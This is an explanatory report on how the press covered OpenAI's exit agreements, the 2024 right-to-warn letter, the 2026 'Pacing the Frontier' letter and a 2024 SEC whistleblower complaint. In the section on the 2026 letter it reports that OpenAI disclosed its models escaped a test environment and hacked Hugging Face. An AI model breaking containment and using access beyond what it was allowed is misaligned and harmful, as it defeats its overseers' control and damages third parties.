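# Press coverage of former AI lab employees' open letters, whistleblower complaints and testimony

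## Who spoke, and what it means to go on the record

Since 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and of other advanced artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories have publicly criticised those companies. They have published open letters, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), testified to the Senate and filed a brief in a lawsuit. Most of them say that the companies put growth ahead of safety or discouraged staff from talking about danger. Headline writers tend to call all of these people whistleblowers. The legal meaning is narrower and mostly covers people who report illegal conduct, whereas much of what worries AI researchers breaks no law.

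Some of the critics gave their names and some did not. Speaking on the record means speaking for publication under one's own name. An anonymous source is someone whose identity a reporter or lawyer knows but the public does not. A name probably makes a claim about events inside a private company more believable, because readers have few other ways to judge it. It is less clear whether a name also makes the claim easier to check or changes how newspapers report it.

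In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training (the first stage of building a language model), left Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. His letter drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), and Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that US lawmakers were calling for new rules. Until May 2024, a researcher who left OpenAI and wanted to publish similar reasons would usually have had to break a contract or risk losing a large sum of money.

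### OpenAI's exit agreements

In the middle of that month, two of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike had together led the "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control systems smarter than people. Sutskever left with a friendly message. Leike wrote only that he had resigned, then added some days later that he thought OpenAI had moved away from a culture of safety. Outsiders speculated about a purge or a secret project, while former employees, who might have known more, kept quiet.

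In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published on 17 May, the Vox journalist Piper (2024) gave a reason for the silence. She had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all of their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which Piper said was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, said publicly that he had given up a very large sum by refusing.

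Five days later, Vox published a follow-up report based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, along with the most important of them. According to the documents, OpenAI held staff equity through a separate company. Under that company's incorporation papers, departing employees would lose their vested equity unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days. A general release ordinarily waives legal claims, but OpenAI's also contained the lifelong ban on criticism. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven days, and when the departing employees asked for more time to find a lawyer, OpenAI's representatives pushed back and reminded them of their equity.

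One former employee refused the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat, saying he would keep his equity but could not take part in future sales of it. OpenAI was private, so its staff could sell their equity only when the company arranged a sale, known as a tender offer. Equity that its owner can never sell is not worth much, so the company's first defence, that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, could be true without addressing the complaint.

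A spokesperson gave that defence just after Piper's first article. When Piper asked whether the statement marked a change of policy, the spokesperson replied that it "reflects reality". On 18 May Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before.

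The leaked documents made those accounts harder to accept. Kwon's signature was on a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition, and Altman had signed the incorporation papers in April 2023. A signature does not prove that the signer read every clause, and Vox wrote only that the documents complicated the executives' claim. Gizmodo went further, writing that the documents "suggest Altman did know". OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got there without Altman's knowledge.

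On 23 May the company told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it was also releasing most of them from the ban on criticism and removing the clause from its standard paperwork. The ban still applied where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

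It was hard to tell from outside how many people had been released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post of 30 May 2024 on the forum LessWrong, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom five had publicly reported their release. One commenter had received the release email but then realised he was still barred from mentioning the clause it released him from, so he had to write back and ask permission. Piper argued in the comments that the small number of public reports meant little. About half a dozen former employees she had known before the change had all told her of their release, as had many others since, and she had heard from nobody OpenAI had left out, apart from people with mutual agreements. People who left before 2019 did not reliably get the email, but could get a release by asking. Piper's evidence is informal, but it is better than a count of public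 announcements, because the contracts had discouraged former employees from making them.

The threat to block sales took longer to settle. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell and that it did not expect this to change, but did not promise this. In July, five U.S. senators asked the company to give up any power to stop critics from selling. NDTV reported that Kwon replied on 31 July with a pledge not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, with exceptions. Shortly afterwards, a spokesperson said in Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) that OpenAI had voided the provisions in May for "all current and former employees", and mentioned no exceptions. The complaint to the SEC concerned a separate dispute over whether the original agreements broke securities law.

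### Two kinds of contract

News reports often used "NDA" for a package of two different promises. A non-disclosure agreement forbids a person to reveal confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is based on public facts.

Suppose a former employee reads in a newspaper that OpenAI released a model after a week of testing, and writes that a week is too short. A non-disparagement agreement forbids this remark, but a non-disclosure agreement does not, because everything in it is already public. If the same person writes that a particular test failed and that a manager overruled the result, a non-disclosure agreement forbids it, however polite the wording, because it is inside information. When OpenAI lifted the ban on disparagement, it freed people to make the first kind of remark, but the second remained as risky as before.

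One former employee, by then at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, commented under the LessWrong post that confidentiality already covers any criticism drawn from what a person saw inside a lab, so the non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. The commenter added that people released from the clause would still have reasons to hold back, because a lab can punish critics informally, for instance by becoming less willing to do joint research or making life harder for their colleagues, and because many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners. The commenter had always assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, so the contract probably silenced some people more than others.

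Companies have ordinary reasons for confidentiality, such as trade secrets and security. The critics object to its breadth, and few want it abolished. On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's release message, 13 current and former lab employees signed an open letter saying that "broad confidentiality agreements" still kept them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies themselves. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi, reprints the letter in full.

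Reports to government are a partial exception. OpenAI said in August 2024 that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. That month, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Altman to ask which would prevail if the employee handbook and an employment agreement conflicted. An employee could therefore say more to an official than to a reporter, and that has shaped how critics have spoken out.

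### Four forms of statement

Critics of the labs have used four main channels, each with different rules: open letters, whistleblower complaints, testimony and amicus briefs. An amicus brief is a court filing by someone who is not a party to the case but wants to inform the judge.

| Form | Does the public learn the name? | Penalty for a falsehood | Who can question the speaker? | What can the press see? |
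|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | If the signatory chooses | No specific criminal penalty; the company can sue for defamation | Reporters, if the signatory agrees to talk | The whole text |
| Complaint to the SEC | Usually not | Prosecution for lying to a federal agency | SEC staff | Usually nothing |
| Testimony to Congress | Yes, at a public hearing | Prosecution for false statements, or for perjury if under oath | Members of the committee | Written statement, video and transcript |
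| Amicus brief | Almost always | Court sanctions against the lawyer who signs; perjury only for a sworn declaration | The judge, through the lawyer; the parties can reply in writing | The court file, apart from sealed parts |

In the United States, perjury and knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material each carry a maximum of five years in prison. These penalties apply to statements of fact, such as what a contract contained or who attended a meeting. Much of what AI researchers want to say is a forecast or a judgement, for example that a company will not behave responsibly once its systems become more powerful, and a prosecutor could not easily show that to be a lie. An oath therefore adds weight to a witness's factual claims but very little to their forecasts and judgements.

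An open letter can also be partly on the record and partly anonymous. Of the 13 people who signed the June 2024 letter, seven gave their names and six did not. The six included all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI.

No insider was publicly named in connection with the SEC complaint. The SEC lets whistleblowers withhold their identity, but those who do so must act through a lawyer if they want a share of any fine. In July 2024 that lawyer, Stephen Kohn, spoke to the press. The public learned of the matter only because The Washington Post obtained material from a congressional source. Kohn's firm, KKC, said in its press release *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) that the whistleblowers' identity and the details of the complaint had to remain confidential. Reporters could read a letter about the complaint but could not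 interview the whistleblowers, while SEC staff had the contracts and could check far more.

None of these forms by itself gives the company a right to cross-examine its critic. Senators ask the questions at a hearing, and a party can respond to an amicus brief only in writing. The company can cross-examine the critic only if the critic appears as a witness in a lawsuit.

### Credibility and accuracy

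Naming a speaker directly affects their credibility, or how far an audience believes them. It helps establish accuracy, or whether their claim is true, only if it leads to corroboration from a document, an admission or a second independent witness.

Vox's reporting on the exit agreements was accurate even though most of its sources were anonymous. Within a week, documents and an admission from the chief executive backed its central claim. The June letter had named signatories, but Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found the charges thin and counted a single specific complaint in the New York Times article that accompanied the letter. Platformer allowed that confidentiality agreements might be the reason, which is a fair excuse for the signatories but still leaves readers with nothing to check.

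When a source goes on the record, the audience may trust them more, because a named critic has put a career or a fortune at risk. That risk is decent evidence that the critic is sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right about what future AI systems will do. A name also exposes motives that might lower trust, such as a job with a rival.

Going on the record also makes a source's account easier to check, though mostly for people other than the reporter who first gets the story, who knows the source's identity either way. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom OpenAI had fired, wrote to its safety oversight bodies. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, described the work each had done at OpenAI, including who had dealt with METR during its investigation of a security incident. Any journalist can use those details to work out what each of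 them saw at first hand and whom else to ask.

Finally, the company can answer differently when the people speaking are named. OpenAI could talk only about its policies when it responded to an anonymous complaint in July 2024. When it responded to three named people, it said that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denied that the dismissals were about safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). This kind of answer gives readers a second account to compare with the first. It can also lead reporters to frame the story as a quarrel between an employer and its staff rather than a warning about AI.

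### Timeline, May 2024 to October 2026

- **17 May 2024:** Vox reports on OpenAI's exit agreements.
- **18 May 2024:** Altman apologises for the equity provision.
- **22 May 2024:** Vox publishes leaked documents with executives' signatures.
- **23 May 2024:** OpenAI releases most former staff from non-disparagement terms.
- **4 June 2024:** Thirteen current and former lab employees publish the right-to-warn letter.
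- **1 July 2024:** A lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers writes to the chair of the SEC.
- **13 July 2024:** The Washington Post reports on that letter.
- **22 July 2024:** Five senators question Altman about safety and employment agreements.
- **31 July 2024:** OpenAI replies to the senators.
- **1 August 2024:** Senator Grassley (2024) asks OpenAI for copies of its revised agreements.
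- **September 2024:** Former insiders of AI companies testify to the Senate.
- **April 2025:** Former OpenAI employees file an amicus brief in Musk v. OpenAI.
- **2026:** Musk v. OpenAI goes to trial.
- **September 2026:** Coxon resigns from Anthropic and publishes his letter.
- **5 October 2026:** Coxon is due to testify to the New York City Council, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).
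- **9 October 2026:** OpenAI publicly defends its dismissal of the three safety researchers.

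## The June 2024 open letter asking for a right to warn

After OpenAI lifted its ban on disparagement in May 2024, former staff could criticise the company in public but still could not reveal what they had seen inside it. The open letter of 4 June 2024 asked every leading lab to allow such disclosures, at least when they concerned the dangers of AI and other ways of raising those concerns had failed.

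### The argument and the four demands

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues first said that they believed in the benefits of AI. They then listed its risks, from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over autonomous systems that could end in human extinction. They noted that AI companies, governments and other experts had already acknowledged these risks, but did not try to prove them.

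The signatories argue that AI companies know much more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work. The companies have weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with the public, and they have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervise the companies properly, the signatories say, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements let those employees raise concerns only inside the company, and whistleblower laws are little help with risks that no law yet regulates.

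The signatories asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. The company will set up a process through which staff can raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation, and can verify that they remain anonymous.
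3. The company will support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff may raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

By then, OpenAI had already granted its own former staff much of the first demand. The fourth demand asked for the most, and the signatories attached conditions to it. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should try an adequate anonymous process first once one existed. Until then, they wrote, staff should remain free to go to the public. The argument and demands do not name any company.

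### Who signed

| | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Formerly at OpenAI | 5 (Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler) | 2 |
| Currently at OpenAI | 0 | 4 |
| Formerly at Google DeepMind | 1 (Ramana Kumar) | 0 |
| Currently at Google DeepMind | 1 (Neel Nanda) | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 6 |

Eleven of the 13 signatories came from OpenAI. Nanda, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, was the only named signatory then employed at any of the labs. The academics Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter but did not sign it as insiders.

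News reports described the signatories differently. The New York Times reported that the group included nine current and former OpenAI employees. That number matches the five named former employees plus the four anonymous current ones, so the newspaper may have left out the two anonymous former employees, or they may have joined late. The New York Post listed Anthropic among the signatories' employers, though the only connection was that Nanda had previously worked there.

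### The New York Times report

Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported the story first. Barrabi's *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT* in the New York Post credited the Times, as did VentureBeat. Roose quoted Kokotajlo, Saunders and the group's lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, so the group had evidently spoken to him before the letter appeared. The NZ Herald also ran his article.

Roose opened with OpenAI insiders "blowing the whistle" on what they called a culture of recklessness and secrecy. He reported their charges that the company put profit and growth first and used hard tactics to keep workers quiet. He then introduced Kokotajlo as a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division and one of the organisers, and quoted him saying that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Roose explained as a program that can do anything a human can. Roose did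 not introduce the letter until the sixth paragraph. By then he had described a dispute inside OpenAI, so a reader may not notice that the signatories were addressing the whole industry.

Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and that it would keep talking to governments and other groups. She also mentioned an anonymous hotline for staff. She disputed no particular claim and said nothing about the people making the claims, although five former employees had put their names to the criticism. Microsoft was the only company to contest a fact, rejecting Kokotajlo's account of a product test in India.

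Roose next placed the letter among OpenAI's other troubles: the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, the lawsuits over training data, the actor Scarlett Johansson's complaint about a synthetic voice, and the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. In the passage on lawsuits, he disclosed in brackets that the Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. The disclosure was proper and easy to find, and its placement also added the Times's suit to the list of OpenAI's problems.

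He then reported that some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism, but did not say which ones. He described effective altruism as a utilitarian-inspired movement that had become concerned with existential threats from AI, and said critics accuse it of promoting doomsday scenarios. These ties are relevant because people who share beliefs may read the same events in the same alarming way, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Reporters can usually provide such background only for named sources.

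Roose then turned to Kokotajlo's own history. Kokotajlo, then 31, had joined OpenAI in 2022, and his work there included forecasting AI progress. In an earlier job he had predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050. By June 2024 he gave a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2027, and a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. The letter does not include these estimates, so the other signatories did not endorse them by signing it. Kokotajlo also said that he told Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against the risks. He said that Altman claimed to agree, but that little changed. He resigned in April 2024.

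Late in the article, Kokotajlo says that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and that he had been prepared to forfeit all of it by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit paperwork. He added, in a statement that Zvi reprints, that he and his wife had thought hard and decided that his freedom to speak mattered more. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted this.

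Kokotajlo did not lose the equity in the end. Zvi cites an article by Lessig for CNN that mentions its restoration, and by June OpenAI had promised not to cancel anyone's. VentureBeat still reported that he had chosen to give up his vested equity, without mentioning that he had it back. The restoration makes little difference to judging his sincerity, because he expected to lose the money when he made the decision in April. The larger problem is that Roose gave no comparable figure for any other signatory. Some of them may have risked as much and others nothing, but a reader could easily conclude that all 13 had made a sacrifice like his.

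### How other outlets presented the letter

Other newsrooms had the same text and, within hours, Roose's article. TIME, Axios (*OpenAI insiders' call*), the New York Post and VentureBeat published reports, and PBS NewsHour ran an interview the next day, credited to Bennett and Hudgins. The outlets chose different subjects for their headlines and opening lines.

| Outlet | Headline or opening | Main frame | Signatories named in the report |
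|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Insiders describe recklessness and secrecy at OpenAI | Company in trouble | 5 |
| TIME | Staff warn of the dangers of advanced AI and accuse companies of avoiding oversight | Danger to humanity | 0 |
| Axios | Insiders ask for protection for AI whistleblowers | Workers' rights | 0 |
| New York Post | "Doomsd(A.I.) alert": a reckless race could endanger humanity | Danger to humanity | 5 |
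| VentureBeat | Researchers ask companies to adopt four principles protecting critics | Workers' rights, then company in trouble | 6 |
| PBS NewsHour | Staff warn that OpenAI and its rivals take undue risks | Company in trouble, then danger to humanity | 0 |

Half of these reports did not name a single signatory. TIME reported that six of the 13 were anonymous but did not name the other seven. Axios wrote that about half the signers were named. It identified none of those seven people, who had worked inside the labs, but did name three famous outsiders, Bengio, Hinton and Russell.

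Kokotajlo appears in all three reports that named anyone, but each used him differently. Roose used him mainly as a witness to OpenAI's behaviour. Barrabi repeated his 70 per cent forecast, which suited a story about the end of the world. VentureBeat concentrated on his resignation and exit paperwork, under the subheading "Kokotajlo sounds off", then described OpenAI's "ongoing period of turbulence". A named critic with a good story gives reporters more to write about, but he did not push them towards any one frame.

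A New York Post photo caption also attributed to the whole group of whistleblowers the belief that the threat from AI was more urgent than climate change. They had written nothing about climate change. Hinton had made the remark the year before, and Barrabi's article correctly attributed it to him.

Axios kept closest to what the signatories had asked for, quoting their demands for open criticism and an end to retaliation. It also presented OpenAI's side more fully than the company's own statement did, citing Altman's long-standing argument that releasing AI to the public early is the best way to find and correct its flaws. VentureBeat reprinted the letter in full, so readers could compare the coverage with the text. VentureBeat also reported that Vox, which had exposed the exit agreements, had since become a commercial partner of OpenAI.

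PBS was openly sceptical about the letter's warning of human extinction. The presenter, Geoff Bennett, read the line aloud, asked what "these folks" knew that other people did not, and laughed. His guest, the NPR technology reporter Bobby Allyn, had spoken to one of the signatories that day. Allyn called the extinction scenario a theoretical, academic exercise for the time being. He described deepfakes, impersonation and misinformation as real risks and said that, according to the former employees, OpenAI was not doing much about them. He was more comfortable with the charge that OpenAI, a former non-profit laboratory, now behaved like any big technology company. The rest of the interview was about news publishers' deals and lawsuits with OpenAI.

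Bennett asked Allyn about extinction, and Allyn could only give his own opinion of how likely it was. If Bennett had asked what a particular signatory had seen at OpenAI, Allyn might have been able to tell him.

### Few specifics

In Platformer, Casey Newton complained that the charges were thin and that people who sign such letters fail to connect their general fears to their companies' products and policy decisions. He also wrote that they have surprisingly little to say about what safe development would look like. He preferred a 165-page paper published the same day by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the superalignment team whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking. Newton thought the paper's hypotheses could not yet be tested, but that it at least laid out a path from current systems to superintelligence and the dangers along the way. He expected the letter to be a "Rorschach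 test" that people who feared AI would read as confirmation and sceptics would read as another warning without evidence.

In the letter, the signatories had already blamed their contracts for how little they disclosed. That excuse is awkward because an outsider could not tell whether a signatory's contract was hiding a damning story or there was no story to tell. It was also incomplete, because former OpenAI staff could by then have used public information to make a more detailed case about particular releases.

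Hilton came closest to doing this, in a post that Zvi reprints. He called OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published plan for assessing dangerous abilities in its models, well drafted and thorough, then described how it could fail. Because the company is under commercial pressure, the teams that carry out the plan might get too little time to do the work properly, and an employee who realised this would have nobody to tell but the company. He did not claim that this had happened, but his example is more useful to a reporter than a general statement of alarm, since a reporter can ask how many days the testers had for a given model.

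Hilton also explained why current staff might have wanted to stay anonymous. Under the agreements OpenAI employees signed on joining, they could lose their vested equity if the company fired them for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. Hilton gave OpenAI credit for recently withdrawing that clause, but the company could still fire employees and sue them for damages.

Nanda wrote that he had signed the letter "NOT because I currently have anything I want to warn about" at his current or former employers. He thought that any lab trying to build AGI had to prove itself worthy of public trust, and that a protected right to blow the whistle was a first step. He also wanted to make clear that the letter was not only about OpenAI. So at least one of the seven named signatories had nothing to report, and reports that called the whole group whistleblowers were wrong about him. But his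 signature may be stronger support for the proposal than the others, because he had no grievance and still worked at a lab.

### The dispute over confidential information

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the letter was a serious error, mainly because of the fourth demand. He agreed that some form of whistleblower protection was necessary. But he argued that confidential information from a leading lab can itself be dangerous, and that the demand would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose it on their own judgement. He would have been satisfied with a promise to protect discussion of risk that left out confidential material.

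He was also worried about trust between colleagues. He wrote that lab leaders had always allowed and even supported public discussion of AGI's risks, on the single condition that staff kept the company's secrets. If safety researchers reserved the right to expose a product launch afterwards, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and the researchers would lose whatever influence they had.

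Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that this did not have to happen. Colleagues had brought her into discussions of product launches to hear her ethical concerns, knowing that she might delay or stop the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is a good answer to the worry about meetings, but a weaker one to the worry about secrets, since she was describing objections she raised inside the company.

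Saunders and Ziegler addressed the secrets more directly. According to Zvi, both argued that the aim was to create an internal procedure that people would actually use. Zvi added that OpenAI, at least, probably would not create one unless failing to do so had consequences, and that the threat of staff going public was that consequence. Hilton put it more gently, asking for protection only for people who disclose their concerns "responsibly".

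The letter's wording partly supports each side. Achiam was wrong that it would let staff disclose at will, because the signatories limited the demand to information about risks, asked staff not to release more than necessary and required them to use an adequate internal process where one existed. But the signatories did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate. OpenAI's existing hotline would have met their standard only if it also led to regulators and an independent body and guaranteed anonymity in a way that staff could verify. Probably no lab had an adequate process in June 2024, so the exception for staff without one would have covered almost everyone on the day the letter was published.

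Achiam's claim that everyone in the field was free to warn also fits current staff better than former staff, whom OpenAI had bound to lifelong silence until two weeks earlier. It is doubtful even for current staff, because all four who signed did so anonymously.

Zvi, who was sympathetic to the signatories, supported the first three demands but opposed the fourth as written. He doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible, and he thought the threat of leaks would do real damage. He thought a company might reasonably fire someone who revealed its secrets, but he did not extend this to suing them or keeping them from working elsewhere. He would have preferred a government body that could receive confidential reports and act on them. That would remove most of Achiam's objection, because the information would never become public. The second demand already asked for access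 to regulators, but companies could not put this arrangement in place alone, because a regulator also needs the power and expertise to act on reports.

### The July 2026 letter on pacing AI development

Two years later lab staff published a much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Schulman, Pachocki, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI development.

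The list grew quickly. A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* saved on 28 July, the day of publication, had 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir, 2026). Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) gave 1,273 two days later, and the software developer Willison gave 1,324 at the beginning of August. On the first day 867 people had signed by name and 267 anonymously, so about 76 per cent were named, compared with 54 per cent in June 2024. The later letter's named group is slightly looser because it includes a few people listed under a single name or a pseudonym. One OpenAI employee, well known online as roon, said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers thought the pseudonym was cooler.

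| | June 2024 letter | July 2026 letter, first day |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 13 | 1,134 |
| Signed by name | 7 | 867 |
| Signed anonymously | 6 | 267 |
| Largest group | OpenAI, 11 | Anthropic, 533 |
| Addressed to | AI companies | The US government |
| Response of OpenAI | General statement about its safety record | Endorsement |

The two letters carried very different risks for the people who signed them. The 2024 signatories wanted their employers to give up a means of controlling staff, while the 2026 signatories asked their employers for nothing, and many of those employers supported them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that both companies endorsed the letter and that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language.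 A 2026 signature is therefore much weaker evidence that a person would take risks for their beliefs.

More surprisingly, nearly a quarter of the signatories still withheld their names. Some worked at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed. They may have worried about future employers or unwelcome attention online, or simply disliked publicity.

Several people from the 2024 dispute signed again, by name. Nanda was still at Google, and Saunders and Ziegler had moved to Anthropic. Achiam signed too, though he had not necessarily changed his mind, because nothing in the new letter concerned confidential information.

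#### Numbers in the headlines, job titles in the text

Most headlines led with the number of employees or with the employees as a group. Stan (2026) gave an exact figure in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, while Nolan (2026), writing for Fortune, gave a rounded one in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Washenko (2026) left the number out of the headline *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, but the Engadget article's summary began with a thousand workers.

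*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi, quotes Andrew Trask's estimate that the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. A headline that said "about one in 25 employees" would have given a different impression from one that gave a large round number without the staff total. The percentages are rough because Trask took the staff totals from LinkedIn. Zvi also points out that support was much higher near the top of the companies. People who did not sign may never have been asked.

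Reporters did name individuals in the body of their articles. "The names are the story," Stan wrote, and listed Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist and Google's head of AI safety. Nolan gave much the same list. These people were included because of their positions. Nobody reported what any of them had given up or seen, and readers could not follow the whole affair through one person, as they could with Kokotajlo. When reporters quoted ordinary signatories, they used the short personal comments on the letter's website. Axios quoted two OpenAI researchers. One compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and the other compared the race to the Manhattan Project.

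The articles could also cite a recent incident that nobody disputed, which Roose could not do in 2024. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan described the break-in at some length and treated it as the background to the letter. Newton's complaint about missing specifics would have been harder to make here, though the specifics came from OpenAI's disclosure and not from the signatories.

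Some headlines overstated what the signatories had asked for. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which was a CNN report, and Washenko's headline about regulation both went beyond the text. Nolan was more careful, explaining that the statement did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told her that many of the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. In October, NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) still described the letter as a call for a slowdown.

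Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, went through the letter clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He thought the phrase "emerging risks" could mean either models that break out of test environments or machines that replace humanity, and that readers would assume the first while some signatories meant the second. Zvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, arguing that a blunter letter would have drawn fewer and less important signatories.

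Jacob Coxon of Anthropic was among the hundreds of people listed as signatories on the first day. Axios, ABC7 and Nolan did not mention him, and had no reason to single him out. When he resigned about six weeks later, his own letter went viral. His warning was more drastic than the July letter and followed a summer of alarming incidents, so the comparison is imperfect. But it suggests that a named person who leaves a job and explains why can attract attention that the same person's signature, among more than a thousand, does not.

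## The 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024, one or more OpenAI insiders sent a formal complaint to the SEC alleging that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the government. They attached copies of the company's contracts as evidence. The people who signed that month's open letter made their case publicly, but the insiders shared their names and the documents only with the SEC.

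The Washington Post first reported the complaint on 13 July, in *OpenAI illegally barred staff from airing safety risks, whistleblowers say* (2024). The newspaper had obtained a seven-page letter, dated 1 July, in which the whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, urged the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to act on the complaint. Nobody has published the complaint itself or the contracts attached to it.

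According to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024), the whistleblowers gave the letter to the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long record of opposing restrictive non-disclosure agreements, and his office passed it to reporters. KKC, Kohn's firm, described the letter as "leaked", but had a press release and a redacted copy of the letter ready on the day the story broke. The complainants or their lawyer probably wanted publicity to put pressure on the SEC, though that does not make the letter less accurate.

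The number of complainants is uncertain. Kohn wrote on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. Most headlines used the plural, but the legal news service Law360 wrote "at least one". The Washington Post quoted "one of the whistleblowers", which suggests that there was more than one.

### The four alleged violations

The complaint relies mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011. *SEC Sweeps Up More Companies Over Whistleblower-Impeding Language* (Arnold & Porter, 2023) quotes the rule as forbidding anyone "to impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible violation of securities law. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding. The rule supports the SEC's whistleblower programme, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. If a whistleblower's information leads to penalties of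 more than $1 million, the programme can pay the whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of the money.

Kohn alleged four violations, and for each he cited companies that the SEC had already penalised.

| What Kohn said the contracts did | How this could impede a report | A case he cited |
|---|---|---|
| Banned criticism, with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC | An employee could think that the ban covered a complaint to the agency | Brink's, 2022 |
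| Required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities | The company would learn of the report in advance and could refuse | KBR, 2015 |
| Required staff to keep the agreements themselves secret | An employee could not safely show the SEC the offending clauses | J.P. Morgan Securities, 2024 |
| Made staff give up any whistleblower award | The employee would lose the payment that Congress created to encourage reports | BlueLinx, 2016 |

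Legal Dive, a news site for company lawyers, explained that an agreement can break the SEC's rule by discouraging people from contacting regulators, even if the company never stops or punishes anyone. This makes sense, because an employee who reads such a clause and decides to say nothing leaves no evidence that the clause discouraged them.

OpenAI had already begun changing its contracts in May, and Kohn's letter referred to its "prior NDAs". He argued that the changes did not excuse the company. In the KBR case, which his firm had brought to the SEC, the agency penalized KBR even though it had written its agreement before the Dodd-Frank Act and had agreed to correct it.

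If OpenAI's clauses read as Kohn described them, he had a fairly strong case under the SEC's past practice. But the cases in the table were settlements, and companies usually settle with the SEC without admitting wrongdoing. These settlements are better evidence of what the agency is willing to pursue than of how a court would rule.

#### Why the rule can apply to a private company

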